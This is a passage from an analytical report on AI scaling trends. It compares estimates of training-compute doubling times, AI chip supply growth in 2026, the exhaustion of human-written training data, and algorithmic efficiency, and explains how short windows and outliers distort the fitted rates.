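| Sevilla and colleagues | September 2015 to 2022 | 16 "large-scale" systems | 9.9 (7.7 to 17.1) |
| Epoch AI | 2010 to May 2024 | 333 notable models | 5.9 (5.4 to 6.4) |
| Epoch AI | Since 2020 | Top five language models | 5.2 (4.6 to 6.0) |

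The ranges are 95% intervals for Sevilla and colleagues and 90% intervals for Epoch AI. Yearly growth factors have been converted to doubling times in months. The last three rows describe different populations, so the similarity between 5.9 and 5.2 months is partly coincidence.

### A slowdown, or two kinds of model?

Sevilla and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between their result and OpenAI's. Growth may have slowed after 2017, or OpenAI may have fitted a single trend to two groups of models, since a new class of models trained with far more compute had separated from the rest in late 2015. They also published doubling times for each group before and after AlphaZero, which can be used to test both explanations.

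| Systems | September 2012 to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2) | 4.5 (3.3 to 7.1) | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.8) |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 (3.2 to 7.8) | 4.2 (3.1 to 6.0) | 5.7 (5.0 to 6.8) |
| Large-scale (from September 2015) | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.5) | 8.7 (5.4 to 14.6) | 10.7 (7.8 to 27.2) |

In every row, the doubling time for the whole period is longer than in either half, because the lines fitted separately to the two halves do not meet in December 2017. If they did, the average growth rate would have to lie between the rates for the two halves. For all systems, the first line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the second starts at 5 × 10¹⁹, which is 20 times lower. Each half on its own therefore overstates how fast compute grew over the decade.

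A simple slowdown does not explain that drop, and the evidence that growth slowed across all systems is thin, since the intervals around the doubling-time estimates of 3.7 and 4.5 months overlap almost entirely. Dividing the systems into two groups better explains why the doubling time of regular-scale systems hardly changed. Sevilla and colleagues favour this explanation, partly because a single trend had failed to predict the systems that came after 2017 and partly because spending had jumped. Rough outside estimates put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million and that of GPT-3, which used more compute, at $4.6 million.

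But the slowdown remains even when we separate out the large-scale systems. Their doubling time rose from 3.0 to 8.7 months, and theirs is the only row in which the intervals for the two halves do not overlap. Both explanations therefore involve slower growth for the largest models after 2017, which agrees with the kinked curves that Epoch AI and Lohn later fitted.

The early large-scale trend shows how a short window can mislead. It is a line fitted to seven systems released over 27 months, and it accounts for 95% of the variation in the logarithm of their compute, the best fit of any group in the comparison. The upper end of the 95% interval for its doubling time is 3.5 months, but over the next four years the doubling time was more than twice that. The interval covers the uncertainty in fitting one line to seven systems, but not the possibility that the trend would later change.

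The estimates also depend on where the analyst splits the data. When Sevilla and colleagues split their sample at 2016 instead of at AlphaZero, the doubling times for all systems change to 5.3 months before the split and 6.7 months after it. The doubling time for the whole period, 5.6 months, now lies between the two, as expected. The earlier split moves the 2017 AlphaGo systems from the end of the first window to near the start of the second.

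The definition of a large-scale system is also open to question. Sevilla and colleagues chose the systems by eye and then looked for a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. Lowering the threshold to admit 12 more systems only lengthens the doubling time from 10.3 months to 11.6, so the exact cut-off is not a big problem. The type of definition matters more. Epoch AI later replaced the threshold with a running top 10. On the same data from 2010 to May 2024, the old definition gives growth of 3.7x a year (a doubling time of 6.4 months) and the new one gives 5.3x (5.0 months).

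### Two outliers at the end of a line

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero had such a large effect because of where they fell in OpenAI's window. When analysts fit a straight line by least squares, a point's pull on the slope is proportional to its distance in time from the average date. If one point moves up by Δ orders of magnitude, the slope changes by

Δ × (t − t̄) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where t is the date of that point, t̄ is the average date and the sum runs over all points. An outlier in the middle of the window lifts the whole line without tilting it, while the same outlier at the end makes the line steeper.

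Two unusual systems can produce most of the published range of doubling times without any change in the underlying trend. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and 15 systems come out at even intervals over five and a quarter years, about the length of OpenAI's window. If the last two systems each use 100 times the compute that the trend predicts, roughly the gap between Sevilla and colleagues' large-scale systems and the rest, the fitted growth rate rises to 8.8x a year and the doubling time falls from 5.2 months to 3.8. If the first two systems are the outliers instead, fitted growth drops to 2.8x a year and the doubling time rises to 8.0 months.

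Dropping outliers can change which other systems enter the estimate. Sevilla and colleagues found seven record-setting systems from 2016 to 2022 when they included AlphaGo systems, with a doubling time of 8.5 months (their text says a year). The 95% interval for growth ran from 0.3 to 1.6 orders of magnitude a year. Without the two AlphaGo systems there were nine records, because four others no longer had to beat AlphaGo's compute to qualify. The doubling time fell to 7.5 months and the interval narrowed to between 0.3 and 0.6. The narrower interval is a weak reason for the exclusion, because an analyst can usually get a tidier line by removing points. Epoch AI left the two systems out because most of their compute went on simulated games, which is a better reason because it does not depend on the result.

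### Why short windows are noisy

Outliers aside, a short window gives an imprecise growth rate even when growth is perfectly steady. Suppose log₁₀ of compute rises in a straight line over time, and individual models scatter around it with a standard deviation of σ orders of magnitude. The standard error of the slope, meaning the typical size of its error, is then

σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

If λ models come out each year, a window of W years contains λ × W of them. When their dates are spread evenly, the average squared distance from the middle of the window is W²/12, so the sum is about λ × W³/12, and

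standard error ≈ σ × √(12/λ) × W^(−3/2)

Halving the window therefore multiplies the error by 2^(3/2), or about 2.8. Having half as many models contributes a factor of about 1.4, and the shorter time span contributes a factor of 2 because the same scatter tilts a short line more than a long one. An analyst with half the window would need eight times as many models per year to get the same precision.

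The table below applies the formula to true growth of 5x a year, with seven frontier models a year and a scatter of 0.7 orders of magnitude. The model count and scatter are close to what Epoch AI's 2024 results for frontier models imply.

| Window | 90% range of estimated yearly growth | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.16x to 160x | Anything, including decline |
| 2 years | 1.5x to 17x | 2.9 to 22 |
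| 4 years | 3.2x to 7.7x | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| 8 years | 4.3x to 5.8x | 4.7 to 5.7 |

With two years of data, an analyst could easily report a doubling time of three months or twenty months when the true value was 5.2 months throughout. The formula also understates the uncertainty because it treats each model's deviation from the line as independent. Models from the same company often share a cluster and a budget, so ten of them provide less information than ten unrelated models.

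Real estimates also become less precise over shorter windows. For notable models, Epoch AI's 90% interval for yearly growth was 3.7x to 4.6x over the 14 years to May 2024, but 1.5x to 11.8x over the last 27 months of that period. On a logarithmic scale, the second interval is about nine times as wide. The formula predicts 16 times, presumably because it doesn't account for notable models appearing more often than they used to, which gives the recent window more than its share of them. Converted to doubling times, the short window's interval runs from 3.4 months, OpenAI's old figure, to 20 months, which is close to the pace before deep learning.

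The noisy growth estimate of 10.9x a year from OpenAI's five flagship GPT models corresponds to a doubling time of 3.5 months. An analyst who used only these models could have concluded in 2024 that OpenAI's trend still held.

A longer window can also mislead, because it averages over periods when the growth rate was different. Epoch AI found that notable language models grew 9.5x a year from June 2017 to May 2024, a doubling time of 3.7 months, but that window includes years when they were catching up with other kinds of systems. The catching up ended in 2020, so that year is a sensible starting date for the current 5.2-month figure. Start dates matter most when the window is short or the rate changes inside it. The start date mattered little in Sevilla and colleagues' ten-year sample, where moving it from 2012 to 2010 changed the doubling time from 5.7 months to 5.6.

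### Did growth in chip supply slow in 2026?

The same problem arose in 2026 with estimates of AI chip supply. In January, Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 3.3x a year since 2022, a doubling time of seven months. In October, it reported growth of 2.5x a year since 2024, a doubling time of nine months. Because the two estimates start from different years, the lower figure does not by itself show that growth slowed sharply between January and October.

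The published figures mix flows of newly sold chips with stocks of all chips sold so far.

| Reported growth | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3x a year | Since 2022, as of January 2026 | Flow, although the headline refers to total capacity |
| About 6x | 2023 | Flow |
| 2.5x a year | Since 2024 | Flow |
| 3x | 2025 | Stock |
| 2.6x | Second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | Stock |
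| 2.3x a year | Since 2019 | Stock, Nvidia chips only |

The 3.3x and 2.5x figures are both flows, but they cover different years. The earlier window includes 2023, when Nvidia's H100 went on sale in volume. The quarterly estimates that Epoch AI published in January add up to 91,000 H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 for the last quarter of 2023, a 5.9-fold increase. One year at 5.9x followed by two at 2.5x averages 3.3x a year. Dropping 2023 from the window can therefore account for the whole change in the headline figure, without any slowdown in 2026.

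*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x around the January figure. The October figure of 2.5x falls below that interval, but the two figures are compatible because the interval covers only uncertainty about the average growth rate since 2022. It does not account for growth within those years, which was very uneven. Nvidia's quarterly sales, measured in computing power, rose by only 8% between the second and fourth quarters of 2022, just before the surge.

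Another weakness of the older window is that Epoch AI's database adds chip designers partway through it. The database covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023 (with a partial entry for late 2022) and other designers only from 2024. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, the total rose by 73%. Sales by Nvidia and Google rose by 30%, and the rest of the increase came from AMD, Huawei and Amazon entering the data. For this reason alone, a line through the raw totals since 2022 would overstate the yearly growth factor by about a tenth. A window that starts in 2024 avoids the problem.

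Growth in the stock also fell, from 3x in 2025 to 2.6x in the year to mid-2026. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's analysis, confirms that the 2.6x compares all chips sold up to each date. A fall of this size would have happened even with steady sales growth, because stock growth lags behind sales growth. In the earlier example, the stock was 100 units at the end of 2024 and sales in 2025 were 200 units. If sales then grow 2.5-fold, 2026 adds 500 units and the stock rises from 300 to 800, or 2.7-fold.

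Growth in sales may nevertheless have slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of this, but cautions that the evidence is not statistically significant and that any slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July. Such transitions have disrupted the series before. Estimated sales of the H100 and the similar H200 fell by 14% in the last quarter of 2024 as Nvidia's new B200 arrived.

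The test's inconclusive result isn't surprising. To check whether growth changed halfway through a window, an analyst has to estimate a rate in each half and subtract one from the other. Each half's estimate has 2.8 times the standard error of the full window's, and taking the difference multiplies that by another 1.4, so the estimated change is four times as uncertain as the average rate. The quarterly figures are also less independent than they look, because Epoch AI has to spread some annual, half-yearly and fiscal-quarter totals evenly over calendar quarters. For example, its 2024 estimates for Huawei's and Amazon's chips stay the same across the first three quarters, so they contain no information about growth within that period.

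Other series from 2026 show no slowdown. Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPU chips, shipped twice as much TPU computing power in the third quarter as in the second, according to Epoch AI. Doubling every quarter would mean 16-fold growth in a year, but one quarter is too little evidence to expect that. Epoch AI's seven-month doubling time for the largest data centre also points to fast growth, though it too comes from a short window, of little more than two years.

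These differences strongly affect forecasts. In August 2026, *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) used a nine-month doubling time to project growth from about 20 million AI chips to about 200 million by the end of 2028. Over those 28 months, a nine-month doubling time gives about 170 million. Epoch AI's seven-month estimate, published in January, gives 320 million, and a 12-month doubling time gives 100 million.

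### Missing estimates for recent models

For training compute, the problem with the latest part of the window is instead missing data. According to Epoch AI, Grok 4, from July 2025, still held the record for training compute in September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were newer and led Epoch AI's capabilities index that month, but none had taken the record, most likely because outsiders know too little to estimate their compute.

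Sevilla and colleagues listed undisclosed models as one possible reason for the apparent slowdown between 2016 and 2022. The problem is worse now because the undisclosed models are at the end of the window, where individual models have the most influence on the slope. The missing models are also unlikely to be a random sample. If the companies with the biggest clusters publish least, growth estimates based on the known models will be too low. But a company that has just set a record may want to advertise it, so one that discloses nothing may not have set a record.

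The headline estimate of fivefold annual growth seems to rest mostly on models from before 2026. Epoch AI reports 10,000-fold growth for the top five language models since 2020, which would take 5.7 years at 5x a year. Counted from the start of 2020, that period ends in autumn 2025. If growth had continued at 5x a year until the page's update in November 2026, the total would have been about 60,000-fold. This calculation could be off by several months because 10,000 is a round number and the exact starting date is unclear. But the February 2026 version of the page, which Heffernan quotes in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, already gave the same 5x growth rate and 5.2-month doubling time.

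The estimated growth rate of the largest known training run depends noticeably on whether analysts count the time since the last record. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the largest known run grew 4.3x a year, a doubling time of 5.7 months. If no developer had trained anything larger by November 2026, the average since GPT-3 would fall to 3.2x a year, a doubling time of 7.2 months. Growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 would have required a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then.

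Even if every model since 2020 had an exact public FLOP count, the headline growth rate would be a poor early warning of a slowdown. If growth had halved to 2.5x a year for the last 12 months, the line fitted to all those models would still show growth of 4.8x a year. To detect a recent slowdown, analysts would need to fit the most recent models separately, and those models have the fewest public estimates.

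## Growth in data and in algorithmic efficiency

Training compute is the best measured of the three inputs to AI, though its recent record has gaps. Epoch AI's dashboard gives current growth rates for compute and chips but none for the size of training datasets or for algorithmic efficiency, which is how much performance developers get from a given amount of compute. Researchers have estimated both from less evidence. Datasets seem to have grown exponentially so far, but the supply of human-written text is limited, so that growth must eventually slow. Estimates of efficiency growth range from about 2x to 60x a year, and the usual method assumes in advance that the growth is exponential.

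### Counting training data

Researchers measure a language model's dataset in tokens, each about 0.8 of an English word. The count covers distinct text, so a model trained on the same trillion tokens four times still has a one-trillion-token dataset.

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, later revised with data up to 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of dataset size for about 80 language models. Datasets grew 2.4x a year (95% interval 1.9x to 3.0x), doubling every nine or ten months. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm assumes exponential growth, so the result estimates the growth rate but doesn't test whether growth was exponential.

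There is a separate reason to expect exponential growth, though. For a language model with N parameters that reads each of D tokens once, the compute formula is C = 6 × N × D. Experiments at DeepMind suggested that a developer gets the most from its compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D/20 gives

D = √(20 × C / 6)

The best dataset size therefore grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, data should grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, which is close to the measured rate. On this account, data has grown exponentially mainly because compute has, and data growth would slow if compute growth slowed, even if the supply of text were unlimited.

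Later releases fit the trend. Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and growth of 2.4x a year would bring that to 36 trillion in 2025. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post from 2025, lists 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout.

### The stock of human text

To estimate how much text there is, Villalobos and colleagues started from Google's index of roughly 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token is about 4 bytes, so the index holds some 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they put the median at 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They assume this stock grows by 0% to 10% a year. Google's index has hardly grown in a decade, by their measure, and the number of internet users rises by only 2% to 4% a year.

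They think only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on without losing much performance. But a model can benefit from training on the same text several times, which they treat as multiplying the supply by 3 to 5. The two adjustments nearly cancel out, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

The largest datasets of 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, so at 2.4x a year they reach the limit after

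ln(400 / 10) / ln 2.4 ≈ 4.2 years

or in 2028. That is also the median date in Villalobos and colleagues' full model, which gives a range of 2026 to 2032. If datasets grew linearly by 10 trillion tokens a year, the same stock would last 39 years.

The range of dates is narrow for such an uncertain stock because the use of text grows exponentially. A stock ten times as large would last only 2.6 years longer. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding private messages and closed social media platforms would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half, and they doubt that developers could legally use most of that text. Commissioning enough new text is also impractical, since ten million people typing all day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

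Once developers use the whole stock, their datasets can grow only as fast as the stock does, at 10% a year or less. Past data show almost no sign of this slowdown. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 400 trillion tokens, a dataset of 40 trillion is only 10% smaller than it would be under pure exponential growth.

Developers may hit the limit earlier if they use more text than the 20-to-1 rule suggests. Many do, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues find that overtraining by a factor of 5 brings the date forward by a year. *Slowdown After 2028* adds that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, need several times more text per active parameter, and suggests 240 tokens per active parameter for a very sparse model. At that ratio, a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is what fivefold annual growth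 from Grok 4 implies for November 2026, would need 400 trillion tokens. A 40-trillion-token dataset repeated five times supplies half of that. The 240 figure is an extrapolation from smaller experiments, so I would treat this as a reason to lean towards the early end of the range rather than as a date.

### Synthetic data and practice tasks

If human-written text runs out, models can generate more training data. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues found that the evidence on training with synthetic data was mixed at the time. Models trained repeatedly on model output tended to become more uniform and less accurate, but synthetic data worked well in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check the answer.

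Since then, developers have moved from raw web text to heavily processed and often synthetic data aimed at particular tasks, according to Epoch AI's 2026 article *The least understood driver of AI progress*. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement-learning environments. These are practice tasks, such as repairing a program, with an automatic check that rewards the model for success.

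Token count is a much less useful measure for data like this. *Slowdown After 2028* cites an experiment in which 1,000 worked examples of reasoning were enough to bring an ordinary chat model close to models trained by reinforcement learning. Practice environments have no common unit, so it is hard even to ask whether their supply is growing linearly or exponentially.

The same post gives reasons to doubt that they can replace text. In one study it cites, models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had a few attempts, but fewer when each had many. The crossover came somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. That suggests the training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Later results look better for reinforcement learning. The 14-point yearly rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index began with the first reasoning models, which rely on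 this kind of training, while the rate for non-reasoning models is 6 points a year. So useful training data may keep growing without a matching bend, even though the bend in human text is close to certain.

### Efficiency as a residual

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute newer methods need to reach a fixed level of performance. If the compute needed halves, efficiency has doubled. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 by rebuilding 15 image-recognition models. Matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* objects that the result depends on the performance target. Early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so algorithms appear to matter little. If the target is hard, the old methods might need an enormous amount of compute, and nearly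 all the improvement is attributed to algorithms.

For language models, researchers mostly estimate algorithmic efficiency from models that others have already trained. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual approach to the way economists measure productivity, which counts any improvement that growth in inputs cannot explain as technical progress. An error in the assumed effect of compute therefore causes an error in the estimate of efficiency.

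Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this approach to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's prediction error L falls as parameters N and tokens D increase:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β

They then replaced N and D with "effective" values that rise with the publication year Y:

N_eff = N × e^(p × (Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(q × (Y − Y₀))

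The regression finds the p and q that best fit the models' test results. The compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grew 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.4x), which most people round to 3x. But the formula allows only exponential growth in N_eff and D_eff, so the regression would produce a constant yearly growth factor even if efficiency had not grown exponentially.

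They tested some other forms. In a few, the exponents α and β could vary, including over time, so that newer methods gained more from each increase in scale. These forms predicted held-out models almost as well as the preferred one. None of the 15 forms had efficiency growing linearly. They also looked for a change of pace at various dates between 2016 and 2020 and found a pronounced one only at the start of 2017, but they caution that the test had little statistical power. The basic difficulty is that newer models have both better algorithms and more compute, so the data contain few cases of one without the other.

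### Estimates from 2x to 60x a year

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, avoided a formula tied to the calendar. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score S and related it to training compute C:

S = k × ln C + b

Here k is the effect of more compute, and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Estimating k requires models that differ only in scale. The data included three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. The average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, so efficiency grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x, a year.

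Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it have large effects. The Llama 2 models alone give an estimate of 4x a year, the Llama 3.1 models alone give 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x. Under this formula, the same progress can also be linear or exponential depending on how it is measured. If b rises steadily, the score at fixed compute grows linearly, by about 0.3 points a year, while the compute needed to reach a given score falls exponentially.

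*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher figure. MIRI works on risks from advanced AI. For each of several capability levels, Scher found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median across levels is 16x a year, and a mean using weights he chose is 57x, which he rounds to 60x.

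Estimates for individual capability levels range from 2x to about 30,000x. The highest is for a level that Grok 3 reached first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with far less compute, a difference that a week of research can hardly explain. Without that level, the weighted mean falls from 57x to about 25x. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and one other suspect model, the mean was still 44x and the median stayed at 16x, so the median is the safer number. Even a critic of the method, commenting under the post, forecast that the compute needed for one capability level would fall roughly 13-fold over the following year, so there seems to be little dispute that this kind of progress is faster than 3x.

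In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed innovations from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most innovations had reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. All of them together, including the switch from LSTMs (the type of network that transformers replaced), had reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for innovations they could not test still left the total below 100x, compared with the 22,000x that Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implied for 2014 to 2023.

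Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied the scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 8x at one level of error and 29x at a lower one that takes more compute to reach. Extrapolating to the compute used in 2023 gives an early transformer an advantage of 352x. A better balance between parameters and data multiplies this by 3.7, and all other improvements multiply it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360x since 2012, or 2.1x a year. The extrapolation is long, from LSTM runs that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to 2023 models that used about 10²². *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the dependence on scale as conclusively proven, which seems too strong for experiments this small.

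If they are right, efficiency can grow exponentially without a steady supply of new ideas. Suppose one invention saves a factor proportional to C^γ, where C is compute. When compute grows by a factor of g each year, the saving grows by a factor of g^γ. In Gundlach and colleagues' example, the efficiency advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows 63% a year while compute grows 4.1x, which makes γ about 0.35. Against an ordinary transformer, the same models have a constant 2x advantage, so the choice of baseline alone can change the measured efficiency growth from exponential to zero.

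| Estimate | What it covers | Evidence | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Initial training, relative to an LSTM | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1x | |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Initial training | 231 models, 2012 to 2023 | About 3x | 1.8x to 6.4x |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly initial training, without distilled models | Benchmark scores, with k from 12 Llama models | 6x | 1x to 50x |
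| Scher | Catching up with an existing capability, by any method | Most efficient models, 2023 to 2025 | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x |

Scher's range is an 80% interval around his overall guess of 20x.

### Which differences are real?

Much of the gap between 3x and 60x comes from differences in what the estimates measure. Scher measures how quickly developers can reproduce a capability that someone has already reached. They can learn from the first model's outputs, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to catch up, but it does little to help developers surpass the best existing model. Scher also counts post-training (the later stage that includes reinforcement learning), which Ho and colleagues left out in 2024. And he scores reasoning models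 at their highest effort, so some of the saving in training compute is offset by the extra compute needed each time someone uses the model.

Catch-up is the right measure of how soon others can afford to build a model with a dangerous capability, including a model that falls below a fixed legal threshold. Forecasts of the most capable models depend instead on the gain from better methods at the frontier, and 60x is too high an estimate of that gain.

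Other differences come from the data and how analysts handle them. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues (2025) tried a method like Scher's on their own data and got a median of about 10x, with results from 2x to 400x. Scher's analysis, which gave 16x, differs mainly in its models, capability index and details of the fit, and with spreads this wide the gap could easily be noise. The rise from 3x in the 2024 study to 6x in the 2025 study may reflect faster progress since 2023, but the 2025 range includes 3x. Gundlach and colleagues put the gap between their total and Ho and colleagues' at 6.5x, but they are comparing their eleven-year total with a nine-year one. At the 2.83x a year they attribute to the earlier study, eleven years would give about 93,000x, so the gap is closer to 28x. They suggest that better data may account for part of the gap.

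Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, lists three sources with halving times of six to eight months, but they are not three measurements of the same thing. One is the 2024 regression, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one is derived from the falling price of running models.

Epoch AI's 2026 article estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows 10x a year across all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, though its author says his guess might change from day to day. He notes that this rate would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released nearly six years earlier, even though the two designs are not very different. He thinks better data explain much of the gain, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for it.

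### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year. Growth factors multiply, so with compute growing 5x a year and efficiency 3x,

5 × 3 = 15x a year

which is a doubling every 3.1 months. On a logarithmic scale the two rates add up: 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 orders of magnitude a year. The 2.4x growth in data does not belong in this product, because the number of tokens is already part of training compute and better data already count towards efficiency.

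Nearly all the uncertainty in the combined growth rate comes from efficiency. If efficiency grows 3x a year, Epoch AI's 90% interval for compute growth, 4x to 6x, gives a combined rate of 12x to 18x a year. If compute grows 5x a year, its interval for efficiency gives 10x to 250x. Over three years, those last two rates compound to increases of 1,000x and nearly 16 million x. Even with the much narrower efficiency interval from the 2024 regression, knowing compute growth exactly would narrow the combined range by only about 6% on a logarithmic scale, assuming the two errors are independent.

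How the product of compute and efficiency grows depends on how each factor grows. In the table below, both start at 1, and in the first year compute grows 5x and efficiency grows 3x. A factor whose growth then turns linear adds its first-year increase again every year, which is 4 for compute and 2 for efficiency.

| | Both exponential | Efficiency linear | Compute linear | Both linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
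| After 1 year | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| After 2 years | 225 | 125 | 81 | 45 |
| After 3 years | 3,375 | 875 | 351 | 91 |
| After 5 years | 759,000 | 34,000 | 5,100 | 231 |
| Growth in the fifth year | 15x | 6.1x | 3.7x | 1.5x |

Effective compute keeps growing roughly exponentially as long as either compute or algorithmic efficiency does. If efficiency turns linear, yearly growth falls quickly at first and then settles towards the 5x from compute alone. If compute turns linear, yearly growth settles towards the 3x from efficiency alone. On a logarithmic chart, either case would look like an exponential whose growth rate had dropped, and the chart would not show which factor had changed.

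The findings of Gundlach and colleagues matter most for the third column, which assumes that efficiency keeps tripling after compute slows. If all efficiency gains came from scale, with γ at 0.35, a 21-fold rise in compute over five years would improve efficiency by only 2.9x instead of 243x. Effective compute would then rise about 60-fold instead of 5,100-fold. This case is extreme because it allows for no new inventions or better data. Epoch AI observes in its article that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which would be hard to explain if scale were the only source of efficiency.

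## When exponential growth in compute slows

Training compute cannot grow fivefold a year indefinitely, because money, electricity and chips are all limited. Data on finished models are a poor guide to when growth will slow, because growth that will level off looks exponential until it is fairly close to its limit. A slowdown shows up earlier in budgets, power supplies and data centres, because developers have to arrange them well in advance.

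### Why the data give late warning

A logistic curve C(t) with ceiling K, midpoint m and initial growth rate r starts out almost identical to the exponential E(t) = K × e^(r × (t − m)). Dividing the logistic curve by this exponential gives

C / E = 1 / (1 + e^(r × (t − m))) = 1 − C / K

The shortfall from the exponential forecast therefore equals the share of the ceiling that compute has already reached. The instantaneous growth rate falls by the same share. For compute that starts out growing fivefold a year:

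| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Current growth, per year | Growth still to come | Time from midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.9x | 100x | 34 months before |
| 10% | 10% | 4.3x | 10x | 16 months before |
| 50% | Factor of 2 | 2.2x | 2x | 0 |
| 67% | Factor of 3 | 1.7x | 1.5x | 5 months after |
| 90% | Factor of 10 | 1.2x | 1.1x | 16 months after |

OpenAI allowed for an error of a factor of 2 to 3 in its estimates. The shortfall gets that large only when compute is between half and two thirds of the ceiling, and by then compute can at most double again. Estimates for recent models can differ by even more. *Slowdown After 2028* puts GPT-4.5 at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly five times Epoch AI's estimate.

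Pooling many models reduces the error, but it does not show how high the ceiling is. The shortfall in growth differs by only 9 percentage points between compute at 1% of its ceiling and compute at 10%, although the first can still grow a hundredfold and the second tenfold. Even at 10% of the ceiling, growth would be 4.3x a year, which is still within Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4x to 6x for the period since 2020.

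### Breaking growth into its causes

The alternative is to work out what has caused the growth and how long each cause can last. For the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI fitted separate exponential trends to the number of chips, the length of training runs and the speed of each chip.

| Cause | Growth per year | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x |
| Longer runs | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x |
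| Faster chips | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x |

These rates multiply to 3.6x a year, somewhat less than the 4.2x that Epoch AI measured directly. The gap arises because many models lack a figure for at least one of the three causes. Better utilisation may also have contributed a factor of about 1.1x a year, but only 22 models had the data to test this.

Longer runs account for about a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and they are the cause with the clearest limit. A developer that wants a model by a certain date has to choose when to start training. Starting T years before that date gives T years of computing, but it also commits the developer to older methods and older chips. If methods and chips together improve by a factor of g a year, the value of the run is proportional to

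T × g^(−T)

which is greatest when T = 1 / ln g. With Epoch AI's estimates of 3x a year for algorithms and 1.35x for chip performance per dollar, g is about 4 and the best length is 8.6 months.

Training runs for the top five language models have grown 1.4x longer each year since 2020, and at that rate would reach this limit around May 2027 (90% interval August 2025 to September 2029). If runs then stopped getting longer, growth in compute would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x (5 / 1.4), a doubling time of 6.5 months. Someone tracking only compute totals would wait more than three years to see them fall to a third of the old forecast.

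The date depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve 10x a year, Epoch AI's more recent estimate, the best length for a training run would be 4.6 months, and runs would have reached it in mid-2025. But the calculation assumes that developers cannot adopt better methods during a run, and they probably can adopt some. They can also make up for the lost growth by using more chips, though to do so fully they would have to increase the number of chips about 2.4x a year instead of 1.7x.

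### Spending and cheaper chips

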